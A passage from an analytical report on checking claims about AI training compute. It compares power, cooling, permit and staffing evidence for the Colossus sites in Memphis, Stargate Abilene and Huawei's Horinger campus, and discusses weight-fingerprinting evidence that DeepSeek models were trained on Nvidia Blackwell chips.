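The last row gives 946 MW from the chips, about 850 MW from the cooling and, after allowing for losses, about 900 MW from the turbines. The three figures are close, but the chip figure partly depends on the other two. Epoch AI calculated it from SpaceX's figures, which are 210 MW for a first cluster, 220 MW for a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s, and over 400 MW for a next phase that SpaceX expects to add at least 220,000 GB300s. Epoch AI multiplied the total of 830 MW by 1.14. It counts the next phase as complete because there is enough cooling and generation for it.

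So the row compares a company's forecast with two estimates of the infrastructure, by analysts who already knew the forecast. They had to decide which chillers were connected and which half-built arrays to count, and knowing the forecast can influence such decisions even when analysts are honest. A more serious problem is that the cooling and turbines would look the same from above if the last 220,000 accelerators were still in boxes. Too little cooling was enough to refute a claim in January, but the sufficient cooling seen in June showed only that the claim was possible. Neither check would expose an accuser who invented chips for a site with spare cooling and power.

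The prospectus also contains discrepancies that critics would cite if they found them in a dossier. SpaceX states that the two sites together provide about 1.0 GW of compute power. It lists 430 MW as online at Colossus 2, which leaves 570 MW for Colossus 1, but Epoch's estimate for Colossus 1 is only about 300 MW of server power. Part of the expansion may already have been running when SpaceX wrote the sentence, which could account for some of the gap. The power per chip also varies. The second cluster has 2.0 kW for each GB300 and the next phase 1.8 kW, if "over 400" means exactly 400. At 2.0 kW throughout, Epoch's total would be 992 MW.

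Even the date when the first cluster had power is uncertain. Ontiveros and colleagues reported on 16 September 2025 that seven 35 MW turbines were operating at Southaven. On 8 September, Epoch AI had seen several turbines that were not fully connected, and it dates the start of the cluster to about 19 October. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, gives neighbours' noise complaints in November as the first public sign that the turbines were running. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 110,000 GB200s perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 60 days, so an entire run above the most permissive of the proposed limits could fit within the disputed period.

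### Turbines, heat and a substation at Colossus 1

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory. When xAI moved in during 2024, the existing substation next door could supply only 8 MW, so the company brought in gas turbines. In August of that year the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) tried to work out how much power they could generate. SELC's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) explains that the number of turbines was visible in satellite images and that the model of the larger ones was visible from the edge of the property. But SELC could not establish the model or capacity of 14 smaller turbines, and had only one report that they were 2.5 MW units, so counting the turbines was not enough to determine their total capacity.

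In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) obtained aerial photographs showing 35. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts their combined capacity at 422 MW. Memphis mayor Paul Young replied that xAI had told him it was operating only 15 of them. SELC then sent up an aircraft with a thermal camera, and its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were hot on 24 April.

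Arithmetic alone could not have shown whether the mayor's statement was true. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the site 200,000 accelerators and 278 MW of IT power from February 2025. Fifteen turbines of average size generate about 181 MW, and the old substation brought the total to 189 MW by supplying another 8 MW. That was too little even if the servers drew only three quarters of their rated power. But xAI was also connecting a new substation. If it was already supplying its 142 MW on 24 April, the total was 331 MW and the mayor's statement was physically possible. Epoch had seen the substation almost connected on 6 March, and Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) confirms the supply only for 1 May. The thermal images showed directly which turbines were running, so the statement could be checked without knowing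 when the new substation began supplying power.

The thermal images didn't show how hard the turbines were running, because a turbine at half load is also hot. The 33 turbines' combined capacity of nearly 400 MW is therefore an upper limit on their output. The exhaust was weaker evidence. SELC's timeline mentions a study using NASA data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived, far too small a change to use for counting turbines.

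Thermal evidence would be valuable in a disputed accusation, since a hall full of working accelerators can't be cold. But a government accused of a secret training run could refuse to allow flights like the one SELC made over an American city, or drones like the one Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used to film the turbines at Southaven. Satellites may eventually provide the evidence instead. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. According to the report, heat from data halls, chillers and substations should be visible at that resolution, but it leaves testing this to future research.

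The same report shows that the written part of the evidence can contain errors. It states that xAI received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and violated them by installing 35. By SELC's dates, xAI had no permit until 2 July 2025, when the county health department approved 15 turbines. A thermal image from the day before still showed 24 on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The company's defenders argued that it needed no permit. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a webinar speaker who claimed that temporary sources could operate for up to 364 days without one. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines require permits. People who agree that there were 35 turbines could therefore still disagree about whether xAI broke a rule, and which one.

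The Federation of American Scientists estimated the capacity of a third substation at Colossus 1 from its size. In July 2024 the city's utility, MLGW, had labelled two substations on a satellite image, the old one with 8 MW and a planned one with 150 MW. An image from October 2025 shows another of roughly the same size as the planned one, from which the Federation infers a capacity of 150 MW. The inference was right, but MLGW had already announced in May 2025 that xAI would receive another 150 MW that autumn. The inference also depended on the utility having published the capacity of a similar substation nearby. In a country where utilities publish nothing, an analyst would have had only the substation's area.

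A finished substation may also stand idle. Epoch AI saw this one apparently complete but unconnected in September 2025, and saw cables running to the building in February 2026. During the same months, xAI replaced its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Epoch lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW during the work, then restored it in November because the substation was due to start supplying the building. Anyone who used only the September image would have concluded that the site had lost a fifth of its capacity. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and announced that the site would provide more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch had estimated 340 MW and 230,000 GPUs.

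### The chips inside

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to extract from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can't show GPUs but can verify visible infrastructure and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

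The reply is convincing on construction progress. The report's other case is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows parts of the foundation still missing, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. According to the report, though, the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures", much as SpaceX's "compute power" can mean two things.

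On power consumption, Memphis suggests that Heim and Pilz were somewhat too pessimistic. The estimate from the chillers was within about 20% of the figure Epoch later derived from the prospectus. Other estimates were much looser. For Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists cites a range of 200 to 500 MW from Epoch's calculations and describes it as in line with the published 300 MW, but a range that wide would also have been in line with 210 MW or 490 MW.

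Computing capacity per megawatt depends on the generation of chip. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. That October, Colossus 2, with newer accelerators, had about 1,160. An analyst who has the correct megawatts but mistakes one generation of chips for the other will misjudge computing capacity by a factor of 1.6. If the cooling estimate is also off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 2.2.

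Where images don't show which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers them from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, assuming that chips enter service one quarter after sale. The Federation of American Scientists suggests photographing the foundations during construction, since their layout may reveal how many rows of racks the hall will hold. That would not have worked in Memphis, where xAI moved into buildings that already had roofs. Someone forging an accusation against such a site could therefore give its true power figure but claim newer chips than it has, which would raise the alleged computing capacity by more than half without contradicting anything visible from above. Exposing that forgery would require purchase records or a witness who had been inside.

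## Abilene: six estimates of power and a count of staff

Several companies and public bodies have published figures for the same eight buildings in Abilene, Texas. This makes Abilene a better place to measure how far honest sources disagree than Memphis, where outsiders compared one company's claims with their own counts of chillers and turbines. The Abilene site is the first of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The energy company Lancium owns the land, Crusoe builds the halls, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

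### Power per building

Epoch AI found six sources for the site's power, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW. Some sources are direct reports of capacity, and others are results of Epoch's cooling and chip models. Epoch gives only the range, not each estimate.

Public documents contain most of what such estimates need. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives 1.2 GW for the campus, 206 MW for the first two buildings (due in 2025) and a maximum of 50,000 GB200 accelerators per building. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), which recruits employers to the city, describes two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW. Cleanview found permit documents for a gas power plant with an initial capacity of 360 MW.

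| Evidence | What it measures | Published figure | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's total | Planned capacity of the campus | 1.2 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Developer's first phase | IT power, on Epoch's reading | 206 MW for two buildings | 144 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
| Chips | Full load of the planned accelerators | 50,000 per building | 147 MW at 1.4, 126 MW at 1.2 |
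| Chillers | Heat a building can release | Only Epoch's range | 139 to 190 MW |
| Substations | Size of the grid connection | 1.2 GW in total | 150 MW |
| Gas plant | Generation in the permit | 360 MW | 180 MW if for two buildings, 45 MW if for eight |

Four of the rows agree within a few percent at a peak PUE of 1.4, but they probably all come from one plan and so don't independently confirm each other. A developer who plans a 1.2 GW campus will order a 1.2 GW grid connection and design the halls to match. The chiller row is the only one that outsiders measured themselves.

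Oracle's later statement has the same weakness. On 10 September 2026 its executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* points out that this is exactly six times 103 MW, the IT power per building that follows from Crusoe's figure for the first phase. The statement is good evidence that Oracle had six buildings ready, but Oracle seems to have repeated the design figure for their power, since a measured figure would be unlikely to match it exactly.

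Epoch's six estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building, a ratio of 1.37. The tolerance of 1.4 for cooling evidence therefore also suits the power of a well-documented site. But across eight buildings, the difference between the lowest and highest estimates is 408 MW, enough to power about 139,000 GB200s. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, those accelerators would reach 10^27 FLOP, the most permissive of the proposed limits, in six weeks.

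The tolerance also works only if every source reports the same kind of power. Epoch's facility power at Abilene is 1.43 times its IT power (147 to 103), a larger ratio than the spread among the six sources. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the programme's American sites, notes that companies don't consistently report one or the other. The developer of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, gives 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch converts to about 2 GW for the whole facility. If a dossier included one honest analyst's figure of 190 MW for an Abilene building and another's of 103 MW, the two would seem to differ by a factor of 1.8.

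Even so, the power figures are good enough to settle a disagreement about the number of chips. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* forecasts 400,000 GB200 boards at Abilene with two accelerators each, or 100,000 accelerators per building. An early announcement in Expansion Solutions also mentions up to 100,000 GPUs per building. Epoch reads Crusoe's figure of 50,000 per building as single accelerators. With 103 MW of IT power per building, 100,000 accelerators would get 1,030 W each, less than the 1,200 W rating of the chip alone. With 50,000, each would get 2,060 W, almost the same as in Nvidia's blueprint. Even the highest of the six estimates would leave only about 1,360 W for each of 100,000 accelerators, which is too little for an accelerator and its share of the server. Investigators could therefore detect a doubled chip count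 at Abilene from the power figures, provided they know which chip the site uses.

### Permits and backup generators

Permits describe what a company intends to build, and their dates can be wrong by months. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives 21 March 2026 as the completion date of Building 3. A satellite image from 24 March showed Buildings 3 and 4 apparently complete, and Epoch AI's April survey counted four buildings and 0.6 GW as operational. Five days after the survey appeared, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running. Epoch's *Changelog* records the correction to about 300 MW of facility power, and Epoch now estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 started in late May. For a few weeks, a state filing, a good satellite image and expert analysts had all indicated twice the capacity that was running. The image did show fewer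 cars beside the new buildings than beside the two already working, which was a clue that the new ones had not started.

Forecasts for the whole campus slipped too. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW in July 2026, but at the end of July its estimate was still four buildings, or about 590 MW. Its latest estimate is 824 MW of IT power for all eight buildings, which assumes that Buildings 7 and 8 started operating around 1 November. Oracle has not given a date. Epoch chose this one because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, seven months before Building 3's estimated start.

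Analysts can estimate a site's power from the backup generator capacity listed in its air-quality permit. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, operators often size backup generators for the site's peak load, but the backup is sometimes much smaller, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Applying the usual rule to Abilene's 360 MW gas plant gives 360 MW for the campus, which is too low by a factor of 3.3. Dividing the same capacity between the first two buildings gives 180 MW each, which is inside Epoch's range. An analyst can't tell from the permitted capacity alone how many buildings to divide it by, and Cleanview's word "initial" suggests that the plant may grow.

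The role of the turbines at Abilene also changes over time. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the site runs on its own gas at first and then adds grid power. According to an Oracle fact sheet (2025), the gas plant will ultimately serve as backup. By Epoch's estimate, the first building was fully operational in September 2025, when the site had the smaller substation and five of its turbines in place. Epoch considered the substation's 200 MW enough for the first two buildings, but by its own figures they need 294 MW at full load, which would have required gas as well. Adding the gas plant to both substations gives 1.56 GW, or 195 MW per building, but this makes the opposite mistake of counting backup as extra supply.

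Permitted emissions are worse evidence of use. In JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), most operators reported no more than two minor outages per site in two years and ran their diesel generators mainly for maintenance. The Henrico Citizen, a local newspaper, reports that Virginia's generators emitted 7% of what their permits allowed in 2023. An accuser who presented permitted emissions as actual emissions would overstate the generators' use by a factor of 14.

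Early plans can also be wrong about who will use a building. Crusoe is building two more halls next to the eight, originally for OpenAI and Oracle. Microsoft took them over, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, which projects 672 MW of IT power for them. Someone who relied on the old plans would overestimate OpenAI's capacity at Abilene by a factor of 1.8.

Records of a site's failures can be more useful for detecting forgery than its planned capacity. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that power and cooling problems took the Abilene site offline for days at a time during its first winter. A forged log showing uninterrupted training there all winter would contradict this report, even if its power figures matched the site's.

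### Jobs at Abilene

George Mason University's brief calls employment "the single most misused data-center statistic", and Abilene is an example. In January 2025 the site became known for a promise of 57 jobs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas* took the number from documents seen by Bloomberg that listed "at least" 57 full-time employees. A fuller account on Advisor Perspectives (2025) describes the 57 as a guaranteed minimum and adds that Crusoe expected more than 100 technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. The Texas Economic Development Corporation (2024) had also projected 100 jobs for the first phase.

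By April 2025 the number of promised jobs had grown. According to Best of AI's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025), which summarises a Business Insider article, the tax agreement requires Crusoe and Lancium to create 357 full-time jobs. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) announces 400, with at least 50 in each of the eight buildings. The numbers may fit together, since 57 jobs for the first two buildings and 50 for each of the other six make 357.

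Oracle's forecasts are much higher. In its 2025 fact sheet, the company promises nearly 1,700 permanent jobs across the campus and a planned expansion. Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) reports that Oracle's representatives later forecast 1,000 long-term jobs once the campus is complete. All these figures are promises or forecasts, not counts of the people who have worked there since the campus opened.

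The difference between 357 and 1,000 doesn't mean either number is false. A developer has reason to promise few jobs in a binding agreement and to predict many in a press release. The companies may also be counting different people. The agreement binds Crusoe and Lancium, but Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle has been hiring its own staff for the site and requires them to live within 50 miles. If Oracle's forecast includes these staff, investigators would need payrolls from Oracle and the companies bound by the agreement to compare the forecast with the agreement.

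### Staff per 100 MW

Abilene can be compared with other AI sites. In its fact sheet, Oracle forecasts more than 1,600 permanent jobs in Shackelford County and more than 1,500 in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. *Oracle AI Data Centers to Create 8,000 Jobs Across Four US States* (Coleman, 2026) summarises an Oracle post about its sites in Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. Epoch's survey gives the planned facility power of all these sites.

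JLARC gives no power figure with its figure of about 50 workers for a typical data centre. The Virginia Association of Counties' *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy* puts the power needs of the state's approximately 340 data centres at 5 GW, an average of about 15 MW each. The last row below uses 15 MW as the assumed power of JLARC's typical data centre.

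| Site and basis of the figure | Permanent staff | Facility power | Staff per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, tax agreement (if it covers all eight buildings) | 357 | 1,176 MW | 30 |
| Abilene, development corporation | 400 | 1,176 MW | 34 |
| Doña Ana County, Oracle's forecast | 1,500 | 2,200 MW | 68 |
| Shackelford County, Oracle's forecast | 1,600 | 2,000 MW | 80 |
| Abilene with the planned expansion, Oracle's forecast | 1,700 | 2,100 MW | 81 |
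| Abilene alone, Oracle's later forecast | 1,000 | 1,176 MW | 85 |
| Five sites in four states, Oracle's forecast | 8,000 | 8,100 MW | 99 |
| Virginia, JLARC's typical data centre | 50 | 15 MW | 340 |

The ratios for the AI sites differ by a factor of 3.3, and the Virginia ratio is 11 times the lowest. Oracle's five are fairly close together, but they all come from one company and may reflect a single planning rule. Actual hiring can lag far behind such forecasts. *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the state was subsidising 95 hires at the Doña Ana site, which was still under construction.

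Virginia's high ratio is easier to explain by floor area. JLARC's typical building has 250,000 square feet, or 5,000 per worker. At that rate, Abilene's 4 million square feet would need 800 people, between the development corporation's 400 and Oracle's 1,000. If staffing scaled with power instead, Abilene would need 4,000, because its halls use about five times as much electricity per square foot as JLARC's typical building. Analysts can measure floor area from above, so a headcount adds little to what they know about a site's size.

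### Builders, operators, technicians and researchers

An accuser who says that "hundreds of staff" worked on a run could mean any of four groups, and each leaves different evidence.

Builders are by far the most numerous. Crusoe expected about 5,000 construction jobs. Oracle reported more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day in September 2025, and 9,000 construction jobs by August 2026. The job totals and the daily count aren't directly comparable, because workers come and go during a project, so the total employed will exceed the number present on any one day. JLARC gives a peak of about 1,500 construction workers for a single building in Virginia. *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* (Chan, 2026) lists only 1,217 employees in the whole company in 2025, so most of the builders at Abilene must have worked for other firms. Crusoe's payroll alone would therefore greatly understate the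 construction workforce.

Thousands of temporary workers also affect a town of 126,000 people. *Data centers and the local housing market*, a post on the weblog Off the Kuff, quotes a report that average rent in Abilene had risen by nearly 50% in a year, to almost $2,600 a month. Landlords had turned student housing into short-term lets, and a university planned to reopen an old residence hall. Rents can rise for other reasons, and Abilene was short of housing before the project began. But a forger can't create two years of crowded rentals and traffic complaints after the fact. The check fails if the alleged site was already standing, as the warehouse in Memphis was, because fitting out a hall takes fewer people than building one.

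The people in the table are the second group, the operators. They look after power, cooling and security, and at Abilene also the turbines. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) gives dozens to a few hundred as the usual range for large sites, sometimes less than a tenth of the construction workforce. Operators stay for years, so payrolls, shift rotas and parked cars can show whether a building is in use.

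Technicians from hardware suppliers install racks and replace failed parts. The job figures above don't count them separately, and an operator such as Oracle may train its own employees to do much of this work. When suppliers do send technicians, a forger would also have to fake travel and service records that belong to another company, possibly in another country. Missing records are weaker evidence of forgery when export controls bar the supplier from serving the site, because the accuser can say that the accused bought the chips through intermediaries and repaired them itself.

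The researchers who run the training can work from anywhere, because they can start a job and read its logs over a network. At Abilene they work for OpenAI, which neither owns the chips nor builds the halls. The strength of an accusation therefore doesn't depend on whether AI researchers live near the alleged site or whether the accused state employs many of them.

The author list of a model report is a poor count of these researchers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, for example, credits several hundred people for work on a whole family of models, including those who prepared data, tested safety or worked on image and speech experiments. The list doesn't show how many people ran the largest training job, or for how long. The number of accelerators in a run could also double without adding any authors. Companies decide whom to credit, and a company that trained a model in secret would publish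 no list.

Staffing evidence can therefore refute only claims that are far from the truth. Even at the lowest ratio in the table, a gigawatt site needs about 300 permanent workers, and if it is new, thousands of people must have built it. If investigators can find only a dozen guards and nobody who remembers the construction, an accuser who alleges such a site must explain why. But a genuine payroll of 400 would fit an AI site of 400 MW as well as one of 1.3 GW, so a forger could double or triple the alleged power without contradicting the payroll. The single rack that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days needs no staff of its own.

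## Inner Mongolia: a site measured from above and an accusation without published evidence

In Memphis and Abilene, analysts could check their estimates against megawatts that a company, a utility or a permit office had published. They have much less to check against at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs a large AI data centre on its own Ascend chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's power and computing capacity for Epoch AI, mainly from satellite images. Earlier that year, an American official had accused the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek of training a model on banned Nvidia chips, probably at a data centre in the same region. The official published nothing that would have allowed a similar estimate. Horinger belongs to Huawei and the official did not name it, so this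 section uses it only to show what outsiders can learn about a Chinese site.

### Signs of a running building

The Horinger campus has three zones, West, South and North. Builders began clearing land for all three in October 2023, and each zone now has nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the cooling equipment on their roofs differs. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling. Two buildings in the South zone have many more units of both kinds. Neither pair had gained any cooling for at least six months, so the North zone was probably not waiting for more equipment. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone from their count, although an estimate based only on floor area would have included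 it.

That left four buildings, whose cooling units imply 286 MW of IT power capacity in Epoch's model. Epoch looked for signs of use to decide which of them were running. The best sign is a coloured smear on the fans of a cooling tower. The satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour. Water vapour above a tower is also good evidence, because it means the tower is releasing heat. Parked cars show that people work in the building, and a crane suggests that construction isn't finished. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the resulting history.

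| Date | What Epoch saw or assumed | IT power of the site |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; none above Building 4, which still has a crane over it | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Building 2 starts, three months after a completion filing (forecast) | 216 MW |

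Building 2 looked structurally complete in June 2026, but before counting it, Epoch waited for a local government announcement about the filing in September and then allowed three more months for fitting the servers. Epoch had counted two finished-looking buildings at Abilene too early.

These signs are limited evidence for settling a disputed accusation. A turning fan shows that there is some heat to remove, but a hall at a third of its load would also need fans. Missing vapour means little, because vapour is visible only in the right weather. The images also show the site only on the days they were taken, and Epoch's history has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. If an accuser claimed that a second building had run for two months in autumn 2025, these images could contradict the claim only by showing that the building was still too unfinished in March to have run.

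### An occupancy rate from the whole district

For the table, Epoch multiplied each building's full cooling capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. This reduced the total for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 216 MW.

The correction is reasonable but weakly supported, because a district average is limited evidence about any particular hall, especially one that has just opened. The site had about 224 MW instead of 170 if the three buildings that ran in August were full, and 112 MW if they were half full. No image could show how full they were. The outside of a building is also a poor guide to its power, since Epoch's figures put Building 5 at about 83 MW and the other three at between 42 and 46 MW each.

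Epoch also compared its result with the capacity of the substation and backup generators, which Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article, puts at 304 MW and 230 MW. If both serve all four buildings, then at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 the substation could support 217–253 MW of IT power and the generators 164–192 MW. The substation could not supply 286 MW of IT load plus cooling, which gives some support to the lower figure of 216 MW. The generator range is lower still, but the generators may not cover the full load. The highest of these figures, 286 MW, is 1.7 times the lowest, 164 MW. A tolerance of 1.4 was enough for the well-documented power figures at Memphis and Abilene, but Horinger evidently needs a wider one.

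### Computing capacity per megawatt

Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs in the three running buildings. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents, and the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

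As a check, they note that the site would have taken 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. That is plausible, but 5% or 20% would have been plausible too. The power per chip also looks right, since 170 MW divided by 113,000 chips is 1.5 kW each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a Huawei system of 384 910Cs that uses about four times the power of Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack. If the Nvidia rack draws 132 kW, each 910C accounts for about 1.4 kW, or 1.6 kW with the usual 14% for other IT equipment. This isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch must have used a similar figure to convert megawatts to chips.

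A comparison with Colossus 2 in Memphis shows how much the power needed for a given computing capacity depends on the chip. Epoch AI gives Colossus 2 946 MW of IT power and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger has 18% of its power but only 7% of its computing capacity. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, 2.5 times the 0.85 kW needed at Colossus 2. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports a close ratio for the companies' rack systems, with Nvidia's performing 2.6 times as many FLOP per watt as Huawei's.

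| Site | Chips, according to Epoch | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | Nvidia's H100 generation | 278 MW | 200,000 | 1.4 kW |
| Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Horinger, August 2026 | Ascend 910C and some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
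| Horinger, Building 6 (forecast for 2028) | Ascend 950DT | 135 MW | 37,000 | 3.6 kW |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry on another data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch assigns it almost the same chips as Horinger, yet the two sites differ by 17% in power per unit of computing, so even a correct identification of the chip leaves some uncertainty in the estimate. The last row is surprising because, by Epoch's figures, the newer 950DT needs more power for the same work, whereas Nvidia's newer chips need less. Each 950DT would count as only about half an H100. An analyst who assumed that efficiency improved steadily would considerably overestimate Building 6's computing capacity.

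The type of chip can decide whether an accusation of illegal training is correct. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is below the most permissive of the proposed limits, 10^27. Blackwells drawing the same 170 MW would equal 200,000 H100s and reach 1.4 × 10^27. A forger could therefore make Horinger appear to exceed the limit when it does not by pairing a true power figure with the wrong chips, the same forgery that was possible in Memphis.

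### The accusation against DeepSeek

The main issue in the DeepSeek case was also the type of chip. American export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. On 23 February 2026, Reuters reported that an unnamed senior Trump administration official claimed DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells (carried by The Straits Times as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the company was expected to remove technical signs of their use. The official would not say how the American government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The report does not give the number of chips, an address, training dates or a power figure.

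Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised American export controls in general terms. Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a longer version of the Reuters text, adds that the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances. So neither DeepSeek nor China confirmed or denied the specific claim.

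DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April, but the technical report did not settle the matter either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the report doesn't say which chips trained the model, whereas the paper on its predecessor, V3, did. The omission is consistent with the accusation, but a company might also choose not to disclose chips that it rents lawfully abroad.

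A similar claim had appeared in December 2025, when The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of Blackwells at several thousand. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the unnamed sources said smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia may sell them, waited for companies that develop server equipment to inspect them, then dismantled the chips and shipped them to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but followed up every report of smuggling.

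### Traces in the published weights

The first published technical evidence came in November 2026 and was unrelated to power or cooling. UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined the weights, or parameters, of Chinese models that their developers had released for anyone to download.

Before training starts, software fills the model's weights with pseudo-random numbers. A starting value, the seed, determines the sequence, and the chip's layout determines where each number goes, because the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the core counts as 132 for Nvidia's older Hopper chips (the H100's generation), 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. Training changes most of the weights but leaves some unchanged, such as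 those for words or symbols that never occur in the training text. The researchers can work out the seed and the number of cores from these unchanged weights.

The method did well in tests. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (the Russian report of November 2026) says that a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 reproduced none. The method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300.

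Unlike a leaked log or a satellite image, this evidence comes from the accused company's own publication, so an accuser could not have planted it. The analysis could still be false, but others can repeat at least part of it. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, notes that the public code covers five sets of weights but not V4-Pro, and that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

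The weights also support a narrower claim than the official's. They show what kind of chip generated the first random numbers, but a developer can create those on one machine and train on another. The researchers write that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke export rules, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Mahadik (2026) notes in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies remotely use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia may lawfully sell Blackwells. The result therefore makes it considerably more likely that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but leaves the alleged data centre in Inner Mongolia about as uncertain as before.

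The smuggling reports fit the finding for V4-Flash slightly better than the finding for V4-Pro. The smugglers were said to prefer eight-chip servers. B200s and B300s commonly come in such servers, but GB200s and GB300s usually come in racks of 72. This mismatch is weak evidence, since DeepSeek could have used more than one source of chips.

### Whether heat could have tested it

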